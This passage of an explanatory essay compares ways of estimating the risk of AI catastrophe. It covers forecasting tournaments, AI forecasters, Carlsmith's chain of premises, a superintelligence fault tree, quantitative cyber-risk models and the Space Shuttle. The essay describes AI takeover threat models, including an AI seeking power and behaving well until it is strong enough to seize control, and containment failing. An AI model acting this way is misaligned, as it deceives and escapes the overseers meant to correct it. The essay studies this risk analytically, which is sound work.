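| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
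| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times higher than the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 was two hundred times higher. Discussion barely narrowed the gap, and few people changed their minds in four months, despite the prizes. Some participants also put in more effort than others, and participants later recalled forecasts in which an event was more likely by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible.

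The superforecasters also disagreed with one another far more than the medians suggest. Their highest estimate of the probability of extinction by AI this century was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. All of them had earned the title by being accurate on short-range questions. If that skill carried over to extinction, their estimates should have been much closer together.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

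By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions in its existential risk tournament. It could then check whether the better short-range forecasters were more worried or less worried than the others. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results.

Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four measures of that progress. The first three are tests of language models' mathematics, general knowledge and comprehension of long texts.

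| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four measures, the experts had given the actual outcome two to four times as much probability. These results are not independent, because fast progress in language models would raise all four measures at once. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence because it treats the results as independent.

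The experts' advantage also disappeared over the full set of questions, on which superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Educated members of the public did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

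However, the individual participants could not beat two crude rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The success of the no-change rule is a problem for judging long-range forecasts by short-range accuracy, because the rule always gives extinction a probability of zero and would keep an excellent record unless extinction occurred.

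The institute found that accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation above roughly 0.15 would normally be significant, so a strong relationship seems unlikely. But 38 questions measure skill imprecisely, and luck could hide a moderate relationship. For now, a reader can't use these scores to choose between an expert's estimate of 3% and a superforecaster's of 0.38%.

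The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, that would be further evidence that the experts better predicted the speed of AI progress. It would be weaker evidence about whose estimates of the danger were better, because the two sides of the adversarial collaboration largely agreed about AI's future abilities but still disagreed widely about how dangerous it would be.

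### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions about AI in regular waves. Narayanan advises the panel and thinks it is extremely valuable, despite his view of extinction forecasts. The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for slow progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

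| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are thus five times higher if progress is rapid. Both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress, which is a reason to take the right-hand column more seriously than their forecasts would have suggested at the time. A near-term result could also bear on a long-term estimate, because by 2030 people will know roughly which kind of progress happened, and an expert who answered both questions has already said what the estimate should then be.

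Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute developed "conditional trees", a way of finding cruxes about the risk from AI. Suppose an expert puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and says it would be 30% if a certain event happened by 2030. If the expert thinks the event has a 20% chance, their estimate if it doesn't happen must be 5%, since 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. An expert who says 9% instead is being inconsistent, and one who still says 10% after the event happens has not updated as they said they would. This checks the expert's reasoning, but not whether 10% was right to begin with.

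The panel also asked about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, a disaster small enough for people to observe and score. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave it 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16% chance by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters.

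Those forecasts can be checked, but they are too similar to show which group judges AI better. The superforecasters were slightly more worried on this question. The large disagreement in the 2022 tournament seems to have been more about how severe the harm from AI could become than about whether AI will do serious harm, and an accident that kills 50 people would not settle that disagreement.

Even when events are observable, the wording of the question can decide whether a forecaster gets credit for anticipating them. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute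 said this did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

### AI forecasters

A newer option is to ask AI systems for the estimate. They can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply, which makes their short-range accuracy much easier to measure than any person's. The institute's ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters on dataset questions, which come from published series such as share prices and economic statistics, and on market questions, which come from prediction markets and similar platforms.

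In October 2025 the best language model was still clearly less accurate than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for the superforecasters. These are roughly the scores forecasters would get if their estimates were always 32 and 28 percentage points away from the outcome (0 or 100%), respectively.

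By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, combines several language models that search for information and draft forecasts with another that reviews the reasoning. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would appear about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was between 14% and 16%. These results don't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the institute claims only that parity is likely.

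The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has extended them statistically since then. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that these forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in the autumn of 2026.

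Good Judgment's more serious objection is that the AIs may be copying market prices. On market questions, ForecastBench gives them the current price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and found that 442 had done worse than the price they were given and none had reliably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but it won't help with extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet and so no market price for that risk deserves much trust.

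Live competitions also suggest that AIs are close to the best human forecasters, and perhaps level with them. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform, beat AI systems in each of four quarterly comparisons in 2024 and 2025. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the platform's seasonal cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and that its questions look only four months ahead.

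### Forecasting the smaller disasters

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began to publish AI systems' forecasts of catastrophe. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which several leading language models estimate the chances of various disasters and update their estimates almost in real time.

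Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, says that AIRO covers disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of 10% of the world's population. He notes that Tetlock, who is part of the project, normally tests a forecast by setting a deadline and waiting, which is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is that everyone will die. Smaller losses can be observed and may tell us something about larger ones.

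The AI forecasters put the chance that AI causes the largest disaster on that scale at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Human experts on the institute's panel estimate the chance from AI at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The two sets of estimates for AI are of the same order of magnitude, but this is weak confirmation. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many estimates of this risk, so the two groups' errors are probably correlated.

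How much small disasters reveal about the risk of a large one depends on how quickly disasters become rarer as they get bigger. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, is nearly six tenfold increases away from a disaster that kills a thousand. If each tenfold increase makes a disaster half as likely, about one in 60 disasters that kill at least a thousand people would kill at least 800 million. If each increase makes it a tenth as likely, the figure is one in 800,000. A decade of data on small disasters might be enough to distinguish between these two cases, provided that the same pattern holds for the largest disasters.

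Good forecasts of the smaller events on AIRO's list might support its estimate of the risk from accidents and deliberate misuse, since failures in power grids and attacks with engineered diseases come in many sizes. They would leave the risk of an AI takeover, the route to catastrophe that most worries Hubinger, almost untested. An AI that planned to seize control would have good reason to behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so the record of small disasters would look reassuring until then.

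### Whether skill on short questions carries over

Superforecasters and AI forecasters usually do well by starting from how often similar events have happened and then adjusting a little for what is different this time. On AI progress, this method has repeatedly produced forecasts that were too low. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous unsolved questions in mathematics, that year. He wonders whether AI is an exception, where reasoning from one big idea, such as the steady gains from training larger models, works better than the usual method. Tetlock called forecasters who reason from one big idea "hedgehogs" and found that they did worst at predicting politics.

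Some of the experts he spoke to see no anomaly. A forecaster who gives many things a 5% chance should expect about one in twenty of them to happen, and since AI capabilities tend to improve together, several years of surprises may reflect a single large error. This is a fair defence of the forecasters' general skill, but it is less help to someone who wants to use their estimates of AI catastrophe, because the same error would affect all of those estimates.

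A forecast of catastrophe also tends to be conditional, as in "if someone builds a superintelligence, what happens?" About a year before Alexander wrote, the institute tested AI forecasters on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts he consulted expected gradual improvement but thought the AIs were still behind top superforecasters. Telling an AI to adopt the view that progress will be fast doesn't seem to help either, because the AI raises its answers to every question about AI without working out what would follow from that view.

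Very small probabilities are also hard to check. Telling whether a forecaster who says 0.1% is right or the true rate is 1% takes about 300 independent events that the forecaster put at 0.1%, because even at a true rate of 1% there is a 5% chance that none of them happens. Few people have made that many such forecasts. Most forecasting tournaments score events that could plausibly go either way, so being a superforecaster is little evidence that someone can tell a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk.

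Developers can test an AI forecaster by giving it only the information available at some earlier date and comparing its forecasts with what followed. People can't be tested this way because they can't forget later events. Companies already run such tests on AIs over short periods to improve their systems. Alexander's ideal experiment would remove all knowledge of modern events from an AI and have it forecast the decades that came next, which would measure long-range skill without a long wait. The developers would have to make sure that no later knowledge had leaked in. The test could cover wars, pandemics and new technologies, but not human extinction, which has never happened.

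## How formal models produce a probability of AI catastrophe

As with expert judgement, nobody can score a formal model of human extinction against the outcome, but other people can check and change the model's inputs. The simplest models multiply a few probabilities together. Fault trees can also handle alternative routes to the same failure, and Bayesian networks can allow for causes that affect several steps at once. Each addition requires more inputs, and for AI most of the inputs are expert judgements.

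### A chain of conditional probabilities

The best-known example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), by a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. It estimates the chance that, by 2070, AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. Carlsmith uses Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so some people could survive it.

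The inputs are probabilities for six premises. Each probability after the first assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so the calculation is

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1 and 2) × … × P(6 | 1 to 5),

where the vertical bar means "given". The last column below shows how far the final result moves if one premise falls or rises by ten percentage points (up to a maximum of 100%) and the others stay the same.

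| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product | Final result if only this premise moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% | 4.3–5.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 4.5–5.8% |
| 3. It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 3.9–6.4% |
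| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 4.3–5.9% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 3.9–6.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 4.6–5.4% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5% and says he would add perhaps one or two percentage points for catastrophes that don't fit every premise. For example, someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

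He gives reasons for each number. On the third premise, he expects it to be very hard to build an AI that would never seek power. But an AI only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and he thinks ordinary testing would expose many of those where it behaves badly. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is much less severe than the end of human control.

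In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so it doesn't show which premises he had changed his mind about. Raising the probability of either the third or the fifth premise from 40% to 80% would double his original estimate, but raising any one of the others to 100% would leave it below 8%. He must therefore have raised the third premise, the fifth, or several at once.

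Small changes to the premises can change the result a lot when they all go in the same direction. Lowering every premise by ten percentage points gives about 1.6%, and raising every premise by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, gives about 12.7%. Few people could say whether their probability for one of these premises should be 40% or 50%, yet that much doubt about all six produces an eightfold range. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave results from about 1% to about 40%. To reach 40%, the six premises would have to average about 86%. He reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

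The number of premises can also affect the answer. Someone unwilling to give any premise more than 90% can reach at most 73% with three premises, 53% with six and 28% with twelve, whatever the subject. Carlsmith tried to guard against this by restating his argument in three premises, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%. Their product is 4.6%, close to his original answer, but this is a weak check because he already knew that answer. Using fewer premises can also mislead, because a single broad premise can hide several things that must all happen.

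Carlsmith felt that specific visions of the future like this one generally turn out to be wrong, and that the people he discussed it with were heavily selected for being worried. He says he tried to allow for both doubts "hazily" in his probabilities. Readers can therefore replace his 40% with their own figure, but they cannot tell what his would have been without that allowance.

### A fault tree

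A chain describes one route, and it breaks if any premise is false. A fault tree can include several routes, joined by gates. Under an "and" gate, the event above happens only if all the causes below it happen, so their probabilities multiply. Under an "or" gate, any one cause is enough. For two independent causes with probabilities *p* and *q*, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

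*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) explains that a fault tree can be useful even before anyone adds numbers, because it identifies the smallest combinations of causes that would bring about the failure, which engineers call minimal cut sets. Preventing any one cause in a set blocks that route to the failure.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people. At the top is an "and" gate with six conditions:

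- Such a superintelligence is possible.
- Someone builds the "seed" AI that starts improving itself.
- Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
- Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The paper gives no probabilities for any of these conditions or for the causes below them. It also names measures that could reduce the risk, such as review boards for dangerous research, but doesn't estimate how much they would help. Barrett and Baum said that rigorous numbers would take much more research, which they left to later work. The task is large because the part of the tree about safe goals alone ends in 30 separate causes. It covers three approaches to safety, each of which can fail in five ways and at two stages.

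To illustrate the tree with invented numbers, suppose superintelligence is 80% likely to be possible, someone is 60% likely to build the seed AI, the AI is 90% likely not to make its own goals safe, and deterrence is 95% likely to fail. The product of these four probabilities is about 41%. The other two conditions, containment and human attempts at safe goals, each depend on a gate lower in the tree.

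Barrett and Baum first describe an "or" gate, in which containment fails if limits on the AI's self-improvement fail or if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence they describe an "and" gate, in which the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent and people then fail to contain it. If the limits have a 50% chance of failing and the later containment has a 40% chance, the "or" gate gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% and the "and" gate gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. The "and" gate makes more sense, because a superintelligence that stays contained has gained no advantage.

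Barrett and Baum did not know which gate was right for safe goals and labelled it "AND/OR?". Either the safety measures built into the seed AI or those taken during self-improvement might be enough by themselves, in which case safety fails only if both fail. Or safety might need both, in which case one failure is enough. If the built-in measures have a 60% chance of failing and the later ones 50%, the probability that safety fails is 30% under an "and" gate and 80% under an "or" gate. The choice of gates changes the probability of catastrophe as follows.

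| | Safe goals: both sets of measures must fail | Safe goals: one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Containment: both barriers must fail** | 2.5% | 6.6% |
| **Containment: one failure is enough** | 8.6% | 23% |

The probabilities of the basic causes are the same in all four cells, but the highest result is about nine times the lowest. Two experts could therefore agree on every basic probability and still disagree widely about the risk if they connect the causes differently. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of an uncertain gate. Someone who thinks that containment needs an "and" gate, and that the two versions for safe goals are equally likely, would estimate the risk at about 4.5%.

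Even with real numbers, this tree's result would not be directly comparable with Carlsmith's. Barrett and Baum assume for the sake of argument that losing control to a superintelligence is not a catastrophe by itself, while Carlsmith is 95% sure that it would be.

### A Bayesian network with simulation

Both calculations can be badly wrong if the steps share a cause and the modeler treats them as independent. Suppose a cyberattack has six steps, and attackers on average succeed at each one half the time. Multiplying gives a 1.6% chance of completing all six. Now suppose half the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 20% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but about 13% of attacks succeed, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled and likely to get through the others. A Bayesian network can represent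 this by including skill as a variable that affects the chance of success at every step.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, led the most developed attempt to apply such networks to AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. The output is a distribution of the expected annual financial damage from each kind of attack, with and without help from AI, rather than a probability of catastrophe.

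The modelers begin by choosing scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a method. In one, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million breaks into small and medium-sized companies, steals and encrypts their data, and demands a ransom. The model then splits the risk into four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

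The modelers next estimate a baseline without useful AI, using past incidents, published statistics and their own assumptions. For the ransomware scenario, they assumed that eight large criminal operations had about 700 affiliated groups. They then estimated how many of these groups were the right size, attacked companies of this kind, both stole and encrypted data, and got in through a software flaw. This left about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40. Their central estimate was 200 attempts per gang each year, or 2,000 in total. If 1% of these succeeded and each did $500,000 of damage (both invented figures), the expected damage would be $10 million a year. An AI that raised the number of gangs, attempts per gang, success rate and damage per attack by only 20% each would roughly double the expected damage.

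The modelers used two benchmarks to estimate how much an AI would help a criminal: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which is based on real software vulnerabilities. Experts considered tasks of increasing difficulty and answered questions of the form "If this is the hardest task that the AI can solve, what is the attackers' chance of success at this step?" For each answer, they gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed and revised their answers. The AI's benchmark score affects many parts of the network, so a more capable AI can raise several factors together.

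The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. In each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that this expert considers plausible, and calculates the damage. Using only one expert's answers in each run preserves the connections between that expert's estimates. For example, an expert who believes that AI is very useful to criminals may give high estimates for several factors. The results form a distribution that supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that the expected annual damage is more than $1 billion".

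### What the cyber models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found a higher expected loss when attackers had unrestricted use of the best AI available in October 2025. The largest proportional rise was in the scenario where amateurs use fraudulent emails to redirect companies' payments. Expected losses rose further when attackers had a hypothetical AI that could solve even the hardest benchmark tasks.

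In the other two scenarios, espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the expected loss. Part of the explanation may be real, since an unreliable tool can slow down a skilled attacker. But part of it seems to be an artefact of how the estimates were made into distributions. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the model uses a distribution with the mean

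(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

If the lowest possible number of gangs is 1, the most likely is 10 and the highest is 40, the mean is 13.5. If an estimator then considers the effect of AI and keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 5 to 15, the mean falls to 10. The expected loss drops by about a quarter, although nobody has said that AI would deter any gangs. Murray and colleagues noticed that their estimators had narrowed the ranges in this way. They could see this because the model kept every input.

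Nine human experts estimated the effects of AI in the ransomware scenario for smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model playing five security specialists. On the one scenario that both groups assessed, the language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human estimates produced a much larger total increase in risk, in places more than ten times the language model's. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

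Some experts also made mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Neither error would be visible in a single overall estimate.

None of this measures the risk of extinction, because in all nine scenarios the harm is financial and the attackers are people. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control over AI too, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, and some steps would not carry over easily. For example, loss of control over AI has no baseline rate from before AI existed. Their selection of scenarios also favours attacks that have happened before, and they recommend modelling very rare and very severe events separately because their method probably understates them.

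The cyber models can be checked against recorded losses, an advantage that no model of extinction can have. If a model predicts that AI will multiply annual losses by ten, and consistent records show no increase, something in the model is wrong and its builders can look for the error.

### Replacing inputs and finding the ones that matter

Carlsmith invites readers to assign their own probability to his first premise, that sufficiently capable AI becomes feasible by 2070. A reader who has watched the progress of the past five years might replace his 65% with 95%, which raises the probability of catastrophe to 7.5%. Even complete certainty would raise it to only 7.9%. Faster progress alone therefore accounts for little of the gap between Carlsmith's original estimate and a much higher one. Most of the gap must come from the premises about whether people can build AI that doesn't seek power,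 and whether they can stop AI that does.

Other researchers can also divide the work by premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table matching its claims to Carlsmith's premises, so readers can see which part of his argument each body of evidence bears on. The claims are closely related to his premises but not identical, so a probability assigned to one doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

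When a model's inputs are written down, reviewers can find errors that they would miss if they saw only the total. As a test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber model, along with the reasons for them, before sending it to an expert reviewer. The reviewer objected to all three. This is only modest evidence that experts would catch a bad number in a model of AI takeover, because the test used one reviewer and the cyber field has many past cases to draw on.

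A model can also show which input matters most, through a sensitivity analysis. The simplest version changes one input at a time, as in the last column of the table of Carlsmith's premises, where the third and fifth have the most effect. But that ranking depends on changing each premise by ten percentage points. Because the model only multiplies the premises, lowering any one of them by a tenth of its own value lowers the result by a tenth. A useful analysis varies each input across the range that someone finds plausible. For a person who is unsure whether the third premise is 20% or 80% likely, the result runs from 2.6% to 10.3%. If the same person puts the sixth premise between 90% and 100%, the result runs only from 4.9% to 5.4%. This person would learn far more about the risk from further research on the third premise than on the sixth.

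Murray and colleagues used two more formal measures for the cyber models. One is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory and divides a change in the total among the factors that caused it. In a model that multiplies its factors, each factor's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.5, their chance of success by 2 and the damage from each successful attack by 1.2, but doesn't change the number of attempts. Expected damage is then 3.6 times as high, and the shares are 32% for the number of attackers, 54% for the chance of success and 14% for the damage from each successful attack. In the nine actual models, no factor was consistently the most important, although the number of attempts never ranked first.

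The second measure, Borgonovo's delta, is how much the distribution of total risk would shift, on average, if someone learned the true value of one factor. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on any one would leave most of it in place.

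## Whether a formal model is more rigorous than expert judgement

A sensitivity analysis can show which inputs most affect a model's result, but not whether that result is more accurate than an expert's guess. Finding that out requires comparing models with experts on questions whose outcomes are known.

Touzet and colleagues argue for modelling AI risk partly on the grounds that industries such as nuclear power and aviation became much safer while relying on risk models. They claim only that modelling is part of the explanation, which is sensible because these industries also have strict regulators and investigate accidents thoroughly. Psychology offers a better test because researchers have compared formulas directly with the professionals they might replace.

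### Formulas against professionals

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies of predictions such as which students would do badly at college and which prisoners would break parole. Each study compared a simple statistical formula with people who made such predictions for a living. The formula did at least as well in nearly all of them.

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call the two methods clinical and mechanical. In the clinical method, a person weighs the information in their head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed rule always turns the same information into the same prediction. Of the 136 comparative studies then available, the mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64, the two were about equal in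 another 64, and the clinical method was clearly more accurate in eight.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of predictions about health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, and professionals were in 6% to 16%. More experienced professionals did no better against the formulas. Professionals did relatively worse when they had interview material, which suggests that extra information can make people's predictions less accurate when they have no fixed way of weighing it.

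Formulas have a modest advantage over expert judgement in predicting whether students will fail or prisoners will reoffend. The advantage comes from having thousands of cases a year, which let researchers fit a formula to past cases and test it on new ones. Researchers cannot do this for AI catastrophe because there are no past human extinctions to which they could fit a model's weights.

A 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg is closer to the situation in AI, because his formulas were fitted to the experts' judgements and not to the outcomes. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had used a personality test to class 861 patients as psychotic or neurotic, and Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's judgements. Most of the formulas diagnosed the patients more accurately than the psychologists they imitated, though the gain was small. A formula has the advantage that its weights don't drift from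 case to case as a person's do. AI experts' judgements drift too. Christiano gives different figures on different days, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. But Goldberg could average out the drift over hundreds of judgements by the same person, whereas an AI expert usually fills in a model only once, and their mood at the time can affect the numbers they enter.

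### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle is a better comparison for rare disasters than parole or psychiatry. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost it twice, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on *Challenger*, Richard Feynman found that estimates of the risk per flight had ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and management the lower ones. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

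A safety officer had taken a third approach, using the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a fairer figure for mature designs was about 1 in 50, and that special care could reduce it to slightly below 1 in 100. Since each Shuttle had two solid rocket boosters, even a failure rate of slightly below 1 in 100 per booster means a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone. By 1995, NASA had a full risk model of the Shuttle that put the chance of losing it at roughly 1 in 140 per flight.

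The table compares these estimates with the two losses, assuming that the risk was the same on every flight.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Losses expected in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | About 1 in a million |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| Record of earlier rockets (boosters only, with special care) | 1 in 50 | 2.7 | 75% |
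| Risk model, 1995 | 1 in 140 | 1.0 | 25% |

The record is enough to reject management's figure but not to choose among the other three. Two of the 135 flights were lost, a rate of 1 in 68, but with so few losses the true average risk could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 in 550 to 1 in 19. The engineers' unaided judgement did about as well as a large formal model. Management's figure was also a judgement. According to Feynman, NASA defended it by saying that crewed flight relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities, and he asked why the engineers' own judgement was then so different.

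The more pessimistic judgement isn't always better, though. Feynman collected four estimates for the main engines alone: 1 in 100,000 from management, 1 in 10,000 from the manufacturer's engineers, 1 in 300 from NASA's engineers and 1 or 2 in 100 from an outside consultant. NASA never lost a Shuttle to a main engine. The chance of losing none would have been about 7% if the risk had been 2 in 100 on every flight, and 64% if it had been 1 in 300.

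One formal model contributed to NASA's false confidence in the space shuttle's booster seals before a seal failed and destroyed *Challenger*. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights, and NASA used a formula to predict how deep the erosion would go. Its builders had fitted a curve to data without understanding the physical process, and the data points ranged from about half to twice the values the curve predicted. Officials also noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a test seal failed, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

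Near the end of the programme, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest risk model to estimate the risk of earlier flights. It found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights. The risk fell by almost a factor of ten overall, mainly after each of the two accidents. NASA's figures from this work were roughly 1 in 10 for the early flights and 1 in 90 for the last ones. If they are right, the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was about ten times too low in 1986. A risk of 1 in 10 is compatible with the single loss in the first 25 flights, since it gives about a 27% chance of at most one loss. But the model's builders had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew from the two fatal accidents that the seals and the foam insulation were dangerous.

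Models have also greatly overestimated risk. Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that NASA's early risk calculations gave very pessimistic results, and that its use of such models grew significantly only after *Challenger*. General Electric calculated that the Apollo programme had a less than 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home. Six of the seven attempts succeeded, and the crew of the failed attempt also came home alive.

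How much of this applies to AI is debatable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, so their case differs from AI only in degree. It adds that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to rely on rough probabilities from experts. This is a good answer to anyone who refuses to estimate the risk at all, but the difference in degree is very large. The engineers had 24 completed flights, many damaged seals and the record of thousands of other rockets, and no comparable record exists for an AI takeover.

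### The same structure with different inputs

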